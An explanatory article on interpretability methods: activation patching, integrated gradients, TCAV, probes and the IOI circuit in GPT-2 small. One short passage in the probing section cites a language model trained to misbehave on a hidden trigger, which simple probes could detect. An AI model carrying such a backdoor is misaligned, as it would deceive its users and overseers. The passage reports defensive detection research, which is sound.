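# Activation patching, integrated gradients and TCAV: attributing and probing what happens inside neural networks

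## What each method asks of a network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Developers choose the training procedure, which sets the numbers, often billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the network can look at every number and still not know why it labelled a photograph "zebra" or finished a sentence with "Rome". Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to people specifying how a network learns but not what it learns.

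In activation patching, a researcher copies internal values from one run of a network into another and measures how the output changes. Integrated gradients divides an output among the parts of the input, or among units inside the network. TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, tests whether a human-chosen concept, such as stripes, pushes a classifier towards a given class. Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder to break a network's internal values into a large set of learned parts, then apply the other three methods to those parts.

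### Layers, logits and gradients

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The weights are the same for every input, but the activations, meaning the numbers that a part of the network computes, depend on the input. A neuron is a unit that contributes a single number to a layer's activation. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can study on its own, such as a neuron or a whole layer.

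The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The difference between two logits therefore determines the ratio of the two probabilities, so a class whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. In a language model, the classes are the tokens (words and pieces of words) that could come next.

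A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as one input or activation changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes the gradients for all inputs and activations in one backward pass. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes the gradient as the natural counterpart of a coefficient in a linear model, where people routinely multiply each coefficient by its input value to see what drove a prediction. In a deep network, the comparison holds only near the point where the gradient is computed. For example, if f(x) = x², the gradient at x = 3 is 6, and multiplying it by the input gives 18, but the function rises by only 9 between x = 0 and x = 3.

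### Inside a transformer

Much of the work on patching and sparse autoencoders concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first turns each token of the text into a vector of d numbers, its embedding. From then on each position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream, and the layers change it only by adding to it. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, the layer performs two steps:

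h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer the stream equals the embedding plus everything that the attention and MLP steps have added along the way. The model then multiplies this final vector by one column of a matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get the logit of one token, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out. So a logit is itself a sum, with a term for each component. (Transformers also rescale the stream between steps, but for a fixed input researchers can fold most of this into the neighbouring weights.)

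Each component's output depends on what earlier components added, so an early component can have a tiny term in that sum and still matter a great deal through its effect on later ones. Measuring its whole effect requires changing it and letting the rest of the network run.

The attention step runs several attention heads in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at each position available to it, scales the results and applies softmax. The resulting weights determine how much of each value the head mixes in. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step consists of two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them. As *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains, heads move information between positions,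 whereas the MLP applies the same function to each position separately. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", what the model computes at "Colosseum" can affect the next word only if some head carries it to the final position, where the model makes its prediction.

### Directions and linear probes

An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and researchers often describe its content using directions in that space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a fixed direction. The dot product of the activation with that direction then measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction shifts the network's behaviour accordingly. The hypothesis holds for many concepts and fails for some, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation. Concept activation vectors and sparse autoencoders both rely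 on it.

Single neurons would be easier to study than directions, but one neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network represents far more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap a little and each neuron takes part in many of them. This explanation remains a hypothesis for large language models, and such neurons can also appear in networks that have enough neurons to give each concept its own.

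A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding such a direction. A researcher collects activations for inputs with known labels, say true and false statements, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the activation:

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here h is the activation, W and b are what the probe learns, and g converts the result into a prediction. Training the probe doesn't change the network. If the probe does well on new examples, the property is linearly decodable at that layer. Even this modest conclusion needs a control, because a probe may succeed through its own capacity to fit patterns. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and measuring how far the real probe outperforms it.

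### Encoded information and used information

A good probe result shows that an activation encodes some information, but not that the network uses it. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a probe can detect it many layers later even if no later component uses it. A probe may also have detected something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech.

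In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer language model, play both sides of 28 conversations between characters at four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor. The characters never stated their credentials. Okamoto and Sarti then trained probes to predict the partner's level from the model's activations just before it replied. Accuracy peaked at 79% at layer 8 and was close to chance (25%) by layer 40.

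Next they took pairs of conversations that differed in one participant's expertise and added the difference in activations to one of the runs, one layer at a time. On a scale from 0 (none of the difference reaches the last layer) to 1 (all of it does), the effect was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36. Expertise was easiest to read at a layer where changing it had almost no effect on the last layer. The experiment used only one model and a small synthetic corpus, and the scale relies on a probe at the last layer, where probes decode expertise badly. They also compared final-layer activations with and without the change, which required no probe, and found the transition in roughly the same range of layers.

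Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a milder split between what a probe detects and what affects the model's answers in Gemma-2-9B. They trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones and used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into latents, the autoencoder's learned units. They ranked the latents by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. The two top-100 lists had only 12 latents in common. On statements held out from the ranking, removing 28 latents that scored high on both measures flipped 12% of the model's answers. Removing 28 that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 8.5%, and removing 28 random ones flipped 1%. The paper's headline contrast is 27% against 6%, but the held-out figures are the fairer test. They show that the latents weighted heavily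 only by the probe clearly affected the answers, but that probe weight was a poor guide to which latents mattered most.

A probe's failure to read something from a network's activations also doesn't prove that the network ignores it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in the middle layers of vision transformers that count objects, the activations at image patches containing objects influenced the count, even though probes could read the count from them only weakly. By the final layers, probes could read the count well, but the activations no longer influenced it.

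To settle the matter one has to interfere with the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the language model BERT. If w is the direction that a probe has found, the following step deletes it from the activation:

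h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w

"Amnesic Probing" repeatedly trained new linear probes to find a property in BERT's representations, removed what each probe could decode, and then measured how BERT's predictions changed. How accurately a probe could decode a property did not correlate with how important the property was for the task. Unchanged predictions after a removal would not have proved that the information was unused, because a network can hold the same information in several places.

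For some purposes, such as a monitor that only has to raise an alarm, it is enough that the model encodes the information, whether or not it acts on it. Barez and colleagues cite a language model that researchers had trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger. Simple linear probes separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly.

### The questions side by side

Patching starts from two inputs, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers use it to find which components carry the difference that leads the network to output "Rome" for the first and "Paris" for the second. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), who give this example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the method traces only that difference. A component that detects that the sentence is in English does the same thing for both prompts, so patching will not identify it.

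Integrated gradients compares a network's output on one input with its output on a baseline, a reference input such as an all-black image. It divides the difference among the pixels, the words or the units of some internal layer, giving each one a number called an attribution. The attributions add up to the difference.

Li points out in *Detecting Concepts* that the importance of a single pixel rarely means much to a person. TCAV, which Kim and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), works with concepts instead. The user can choose a concept after training and define it by examples, such as pictures of striped things, with random pictures for contrast. A TCAV score of 0.8 for stripes and the class "zebra" means that moving the network's activations slightly in the stripe direction raises the network's zebra score for 80% of the zebra images. The TCAV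 score describes a whole class, so it doesn't explain why the network labelled a particular picture as it did.

A sparse autoencoder has no output of the original network in view at all. It learns to rebuild activations from a few active latents out of a much larger set, and its standard training objective contains only the rebuilding error and a penalty for using too many latents at once. Nothing in the objective refers to what the network goes on to do with the activation. (Papers often call latents "features", a word that also covers pixels and words. An input feature is a part of the input, and a latent is a unit of the autoencoder.)

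| Method | Question | What the researcher supplies | What comes out | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Which component carries the difference between two inputs? | Two inputs, the activations to swap, a measure of the output | The change in that measure for each swap | Intervention |
| Integrated gradients | How does an output divide among input features or internal units? | One input, a baseline, one output number to explain | An attribution for each input feature or unit | Derivative, accumulated from baseline to input |
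| TCAV | Does a named concept affect a class? | Examples of the concept, random examples, a layer, inputs from the class | A share between 0 and 1 for that concept, class and layer | Derivative along a learned direction |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which parts make up an activation? | Many activations from one place in the network, a number of latents, a sparsity setting | A set of directions and, for each activation, the active latents and their strengths | Decomposition |

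Intervening means changing the network's state and recording what happens, which gives direct evidence about whether the network uses something, at least for the inputs tested. A derivative predicts the effect of a very small change without making it. A decomposition rewrites an activation as a sum, which is a claim about what the activation encodes. TCAV doesn't fit neatly into one of these categories, because its direction comes from a classifier much like a probe, while the derivative tests whether the class score is sensitive to that direction. Barez and colleagues place concept activation vectors among the methods that do not generally provide causal evidence.

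### A toy network

When an attribution looks wrong, the method may have failed or the network may really be doing something odd, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical test they could think of told these cases apart. A network small enough to understand completely avoids the problem. Take one with two hidden activations, h1 and h2, neither of which is ever negative, and the output

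y = min(1, h1 + h2)

In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used a simple two-input network as a hard case for attribution methods. Its output rises with the sum of the inputs, h1 + h2, until the sum reaches 1, and is flat from there on. One ReLU is enough to build it, since min(1, h1 + h2) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2).

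In the clean state, which represents an input that produces the behaviour under study, h1 and h2 are both 1 and y = 1. In the corrupted state, which represents an altered input that does not produce it, both are 0 and y = 0. h1 and h2 can be viewed as two neurons or as the coordinates of a single two-dimensional activation, which is (1, 1) in the clean state and (0, 0) in the corrupted state. Swapping their values never changes y. In the clean state their sum is 2, well past the point where y levels off.

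## Running an activation patching experiment

The toy network has only two activations to swap. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that researchers still study, has 144 attention heads across 12 layers, and each head produces an output at every position in the text. In an activation patching experiment, researchers go through components like these and measure how much each one contributes to the difference between the model's outputs on two prompts.

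### The procedure on one sentence

A standard exercise uses the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The natural next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Heimersheim and Nanda's procedure, applied to this prompt, goes as follows.

1. Choose a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt. The sentence above is the clean one. Changing its second "John" to "Mary" gives the corrupted one, "John and Mary went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to", for which the right answer is "John". The two prompts need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.
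2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save ("cache") its activations.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation, say the output of one attention head, with the saved clean value. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
5. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean one.
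6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every other component of interest, and average over many prompt pairs.

A common measure for step 5 is the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Dividing by the gap between the two unpatched runs puts the result on a fixed scale:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

In a made-up example, the clean run gives "Mary" a logit of 17 and "John" 14, so LD_clean = 3, and the corrupted run reverses them, so LD_corrupted = −3. Patching one head gives "Mary" 14.8 and "John" 16, so LD_patched = −1.2. The effect is (−1.2 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.3. The model still prefers "John", but patching this one head has restored 30% of the difference between the corrupted and clean runs. If patching another head gives LD_patched = −3.6, its effect is −0.1, so its clean activation pushes the model away from the right answer.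 The effects of all the heads need not add up to 1, because later heads respond to the outputs of earlier ones. It is best to check the denominator first, because it is close to zero if the corruption barely changes the output, and trivial fluctuations then produce large effects.

Patching each attention head in GPT-2 small separately takes 144 runs per prompt pair, and many times more if each position gets its own patch. For large models, researchers often use gradients to estimate the effects instead, a method called attribution patching.

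The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, such as how much of a drug's effect comes about because its side effects lead patients to take aspirin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate step. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%; after "The man said that", it gave "she" 2.4% and "he" 31.5%. To measure what one neuron contributed to the shift, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". In a related test on pronouns, changing 10 of GPT-2 small's heads had as much effect as changing all 144.

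In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) intervened on a BERT model to test whether it had learned a particular algorithm for entailment and negation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) developed this line of work, where swapping activations is called an "interchange intervention". *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gave the operation a general formal definition.

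### The name task and its circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) turned the sentence about John and Mary into a task called indirect object identification. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

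They then looked for the circuit, the set of components that carries out the behaviour. Starting from the output, they worked backwards with path patching, which changes a component's effect on one chosen target and leaves its other effects alone. The result was a circuit of 26 attention heads. Its main route has three stages:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
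- S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) carry that signal to the final position, where it steers later heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads, at the final position, attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output.

Induction heads and previous token heads detect the repetition in another way. Two negative name mover heads lower the score of whatever name they attend to, which Wang and colleagues guess may be hedging that limits the penalty for confident mistakes. Backup heads copy the name when the regular name movers are disabled.

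To check the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average value. The logit difference fell by only 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model to see whether the two would degrade alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but when a search picked heads to expose a mismatch, the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, almost the whole original logit difference. The model therefore contains relevant components that the circuit leaves out. The circuit also includes only attention heads. The researchers left the MLPs running throughout, and the model could not do the task when they removed all the MLPs after the first layer.

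Still, a prediction based on this account held up. If the model picks the name that isn't repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. With "Mary had a good day" inserted between the two sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. With a sentence about John inserted instead, as a control, the rate was 0.4%.

The task has become a standard testbed because this circuit gives researchers something to check a new method or setting against.

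### Choosing the corrupted prompt

Since patching traces only what differs between the two prompts, the corruption decides what an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt the John and Mary sentence, including these:

| Corrupted version | What changes | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer becomes "John", the first name instead of the second | Where the model represents which name is the answer, or its position |
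| Mary and John … Mary | The answer becomes "John", but it is still the second name | Which name is the answer, but not its position |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Both names, with the same pattern of repetition | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | What depends on a name being repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names, and the repetition | Every component relevant to the task |

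Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed that this choice can determine which part of a mechanism an experiment detects. They patched each head of GPT-2 small and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", as in the first row, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads by logit difference but only one of the three name movers. When they kept the second "John" and replaced the two names before it with random ones, they detected all three name movers but no S-inhibition heads.

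Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring, because they help identify what each component tracks. To confirm a finished hypothesis, they recommend varying everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle, corrupting all the components outside it, and checking that the behaviour persists.

All the corruptions in the table replace tokens to produce another ordinary sentence. Researchers can instead add random numbers, called Gaussian noise, to the embeddings of the key tokens, such as the name of a landmark, so that the model can no longer process them properly. This requires no second sentence, so it works even when no suitable replacement has the same number of tokens. However, it provides no natural wrong answer for the logit difference, and the amount of noise is critical. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used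 noise three times as large as the standard deviation of the embeddings. At one standard deviation, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs became too small to work with.

Ablation overwrites a component's activation in the clean run with a fixed value, so it needs no corrupted run. Zero is the simplest value, but it is arbitrary because later components may depend on the activation's usual average level, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of inputs, which removes only the information that varies across that set. Every prompt in the name task contains a repeated name, so averaging over those prompts would preserve the clue that the circuit relies on. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template so that each position kept the same grammatical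 role.

An ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it matters for. On "The Colosseum is in", ablation cannot distinguish a component that processes the landmark from one that detects the language, but patching activations between this prompt and "The Louvre is in" can. This is the main reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer paired prompts to ablation. They add that activations patched from a real prompt tend to stay closer to those that occur in ordinary use.

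### Choosing what to patch

The coarsest useful target in a transformer is the residual stream at one layer and one position. Some of the results are known in advance, so a sweep that doesn't reproduce them has a bug. If the prompts differ only at the second "John", patching the stream at that position before the first layer restores the clean prompt exactly, so the effect is 1. Patching the final position after the last layer also gives 1, because the model computes its prediction from that activation. Patching positions before the changed word always gives 0, because their activations are the same in both runs. The sweep is informative because it shows at which layers in between the effect fades at "John" and grows at the final position. Attention heads in those layers carry the information from one position to the other.

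From there a researcher can patch the attention and MLP outputs of those layers, then single heads, neurons or sparse autoencoder latents. Heimersheim and Nanda advise working from coarse to fine in this way and using path patching last, to test which of the components affect each other directly.

Finer patches give more specific answers, but their effects can be too small to detect. One remedy is patching several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching the same MLP layers one by one and adding up the effects, in a larger model that was recalling facts. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint patch gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum. The layers in a window may have a joint effect that none has alone, or the joint patch may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them. A peak found this way reflects the whole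 window and is weak evidence about the layer at its centre. Zhang and Nanda suggest trying single layers first.

### Denoising and noising

The procedure so far, called denoising, copies clean activations into the corrupted run to find which ones restore the behaviour. The reverse procedure, noising, copies corrupted activations into the clean run to find which ones break the behaviour. The two often give different results.

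Heimersheim and Nanda use two logic gates to explain why noising and denoising can find different components. Components A and B feed into C, which determines the output. All three are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. In the first case, C is an AND gate, which is on only if both A and B are on. Noising any of the three breaks the behaviour, so a noising sweep finds them all. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the output, because B is still off, and denoising B alone fails for the same reason. Only denoising C restores the output, so a denoising sweep would miss A and B.

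If C is an OR gate, which is on if either A or B is on, the results reverse. Noising A does nothing because B keeps C on, but denoising A alone switches C on. The denoising sweep therefore finds A, B and C, while the noising sweep finds only C. Both structures occur in real transformers. A head that depends on the output of an earlier head behaves like part of an AND gate, and heads that perform the same function behave like an OR gate.

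The toy network, y = min(1, h1 + h2), is in effect an OR gate, with y = 1 in the clean state (1, 1) and y = 0 in the corrupted state (0, 0). Noising h1 gives the state (0, 1):

y = min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so the effect of noising h1 is (1 − 1) / (1 − 0) = 0

For noising, the effect is the share of the clean–corrupted gap that the patch destroys. Denoising h1 gives the state (1, 0):

y = min(1, 1 + 0) = 1, so the effect of denoising h1 is (1 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 1

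The same holds for h2. A researcher who only noised single activations would conclude that neither activation matters, and one who only denoised would conclude that each accounts for the entire output. Both measurements are correct, but noising tests whether an activation is necessary when everything else is intact, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient when everything else is corrupted. Noising both activations at once gives an effect of 1, so the pair is necessary even though neither activation is necessary alone.

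Denoising a late component also brings in the results of all the clean computation before it. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's made-up circuits, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the score of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, although the head is just as essential, because the neuron's saved value comes from a run in which the head was working. Success therefore shows that the patched activation is enough from that point on, but the circuit may include much more upstream.

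### Choosing the output measure

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, since each takes little compute compared with running the model, and trusting the logit difference most where they disagree. A logit is a sum of terms from the model's components, so each term changes the logit difference by a fixed amount, apart from the rescaling before the output. The logit difference also cancels out equal increases in every name's logit. It therefore won't detect a head that only makes names in general more likely after "gave a bottle of milk to", which is appropriate for this task.

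The main danger with the logit difference is that damage can look like recovery. In the worked example, the corrupted run had a logit difference of −3. A patch that disrupted the computation and left "Mary" and "John" with equal logits would bring this to 0, for an effect of (0 + 3) / 6 = 0.5, without restoring anything. Checking the two logits separately shows whether the logit for "Mary" rose or the logit for "John" merely fell.

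The log probability of the right answer can be measured without choosing a wrong answer to compare it with, so it also rises when a component makes both names more likely at the expense of other words. It can't exceed zero, so components that raise an already high probability look unimportant. When the probability of "Mary" goes from 90% to 99%, its log rises by less than 0.1, although its log odds rise by 2.4.

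Plain probability shares both problems. It also depends exponentially on the logits, so the same contribution can look negligible or decisive depending on the starting probability. For example, adding 2 to the logit of "Mary" raises its probability from 0.2% to 1.5% in one context and from 27% to 73% in another.

Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment on the name task, the corrupted run gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03. A harmful head could therefore lower it by at most 0.03, barely more than their detection threshold of 0.027. One of the two negative name movers lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the corrupted probability fell to 0.0005 and neither negative head was detected. Logit difference detected both heads under either corruption.

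Accuracy is the share of prompts that the model gets right, so it changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. If ten components each supplied a tenth of the push towards "Mary", the whole change in accuracy would be attributed to whichever one happened to switch the answer. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide during exploration, but it suits the final check of whether the model still gets the answer right. Even then, the result depends on what counts as right. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives GPT-2 small's accuracy on the name task as 79.7%, whereas Wang and colleagues found 99.3% when they compared only the two names. The difference is probably because the lower figure requires the right name to beat every other token in the vocabulary.

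The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution P of a run with that of the clean run:

KL = Σ P_clean(t) · log( P_clean(t) / P(t) ), summed over all tokens t

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows with any departure, helpful or harmful, so the effects of positive and negative components don't cancel out. However, it also responds to changes that have nothing to do with the task. Researchers may have little choice but to use it when a model rarely gets the task right. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) studied a 781-million-parameter model with four parallel residual streams. Only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed the test of whether the model knew the answer, so the researchers patched between matched prompts and measured KL divergence. The results show which streams respond to a changed word, but not where the model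 recalls facts, because it failed to recall them for most prompts.

They also combined ablation with denoising, using KL divergence to measure the effect. They set two streams to zero, restored one, and computed how much of the divergence disappeared. Depending on the pair, restoring one stream removed between 58% and 84% of the divergence, averaged over layers.

### Causal tracing of factual recall

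Meng and colleagues used patching to investigate where a language model stores facts. They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, using 1,000 prompts that it completed correctly, similar to "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should be completed with "Seattle". They corrupted the subject ("The Space Needle") with Gaussian noise at three standard deviations, then restored the clean activations at one position and layer at a time. They named the method causal tracing.

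On average, the noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a drop of 18.6 percentage points before rounding. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, around layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. They had expected strong effects at the end of the prompt, just before the prediction, but the effect at this early site was a new finding. To see which components were responsible, they patched MLPs and attention separately. Restoring a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention only 1.6.

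In a further experiment that did not rely on windows, they restored the residual stream as before but held the later MLPs at that position in their corrupted state. Restoring early layers then no longer had an effect, though restoring layers beyond the middle still did. Freezing attention in the same way did not remove the early layers' effect. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name. Some individual prompts did not fit this pattern. For example, in a prompt about the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was "Mitsubishi" rather than the last token of the name.

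Meng and colleagues also varied the shape of the noise and the tokens that received it, and got broadly similar results, but all their variants used noise. Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL with token replacement. They built 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers. They also ran the same prompts with noise at three standard deviations. When they patched five MLP layers at a time, they found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise and hardly any peak with token replacement. Across window sizes, the peak with noise was 2 to 5 times as high as with token replacement.

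The output measure also mattered. Under token replacement, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Meng and colleagues had used noise, probability and windows of ten layers, each of which tends to sharpen the peak in this setting. This weakens the evidence that recall is as concentrated as the original maps suggested, though it doesn't refute the claim that middle-layer MLPs help to recall facts.

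Zhang and Nanda stop short of saying that noise inflated the results. They found the opposite pattern when GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, did addition and subtraction. There, token replacement gave sharper peaks than noise, by up to a factor of 4. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

On the name task, the two corruption methods identified different heads. When the effect was measured by logit difference, noise detected one duplicate token head that token replacement missed. When it was measured by probability, noise detected none of the three name movers and two of the four S-inhibition heads, while token replacement detected one name mover and three S-inhibition heads. Every head that either method detected belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit, but neither came close to recovering the whole circuit.

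Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model out of distribution, since no embedding in ordinary text looks like a name plus large random numbers. They call their evidence for this tentative, and it comes only from the name task in GPT-2 small:

- Under noise, probability and KL divergence marked one early head as harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by detecting the repeated name. Its usual attention pattern had largely vanished.
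- On clean prompts, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Token replacement kept this pattern and simply exchanged the names' roles. Under noise, the attention split almost evenly, 0.26 to 0.21.
- Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the full logit difference under token replacement (1.04 on the normalised scale) but only about half of it under noise (0.49).

The even split is weak evidence, because a model that is working normally but cannot tell which name was repeated would also produce it. The failed restoration is stronger evidence. If the noise had only removed information, restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean signal should have repaired most of the damage. Zhang and Nanda did no comparable checks inside GPT-2 XL, so the out-of-distribution explanation is still a conjecture for factual recall, where the gap between the two methods was widest. They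 recommend token replacement wherever the tokens can be matched, and noise otherwise. Their experiments covered only denoising, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

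## What patching results establish and how they mislead

In the worked example on the name task, denoising one attention head restored 30% of the gap in logit difference between the corrupted and clean runs. This supports only a narrow causal claim: on prompts like these, the head's activation carries part of the difference between the clean and corrupted versions, and swapping it shifts the model's preference between "Mary" and "John". Zhang and Nanda found that another corruption or output measure could single out other heads. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result doesn't show how the model behaves on other prompts. For example, a head that handles names in 15 sentence templates may do something different in a news article.

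The result also doesn't show how the head produces its effect. A head could restore 30% of the gap by copying "Mary" to the output, by lowering the score of "John", or by passing later heads information about which name occurred twice. To distinguish these, a researcher has to examine what the head attends to, what it writes, and which later components use that output.

A circuit that passes a patching test may also be larger than necessary, because researchers usually test only whether its components are enough to produce the behaviour. Some of them may contribute nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest judging a circuit by both its size and its performance. For example, recovering 80% of a model's performance with 1% of its components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

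### Components that compensate or pull the other way

Removing an important component can have only a small effect, because later components may make up for the loss. The backup heads in GPT-2 small do this on the name task. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

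In one study, researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is the layer's own term in the sum that makes up the answer's logit. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer's output is swapped for its output on another prompt and the rest of the network responds. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though one would expect it to be at least as large because the swap can also disrupt later layers. In one example, when they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before, and some late MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and would have been an obvious explanation for such redundancy.

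Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in this study at about 0.7 of the lost effect. A component that adds 1 to a logit would then seem to add only 0.3 when a researcher removes it. That is usually still visible, but it would be a mistake to correct for compensation by dividing every measured effect by 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text:

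self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In a test of Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a million tokens of its training data, many heads showed partial self-repair, but the amount varied widely between heads, and between tokens for the same head. On some tokens the model overcompensated, so removing a head that had been helping improved the prediction.

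Some of this repair involves no backup component at all. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final residual stream by a factor that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the model divides by less and every remaining contribution grows. For a head with nothing after it except this rescaling, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

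where S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the removal. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. It also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The rescaling amplified the remaining logits on 91% of these tokens when they used the head's output on other text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero.

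A researcher can check for compensation by comparing a component's direct effect with its noising effect. If the direct effect is much larger, they can then noise the component together with the later ones that may be replacing it. The comparison works best for late components, since early ones often act mainly through others.

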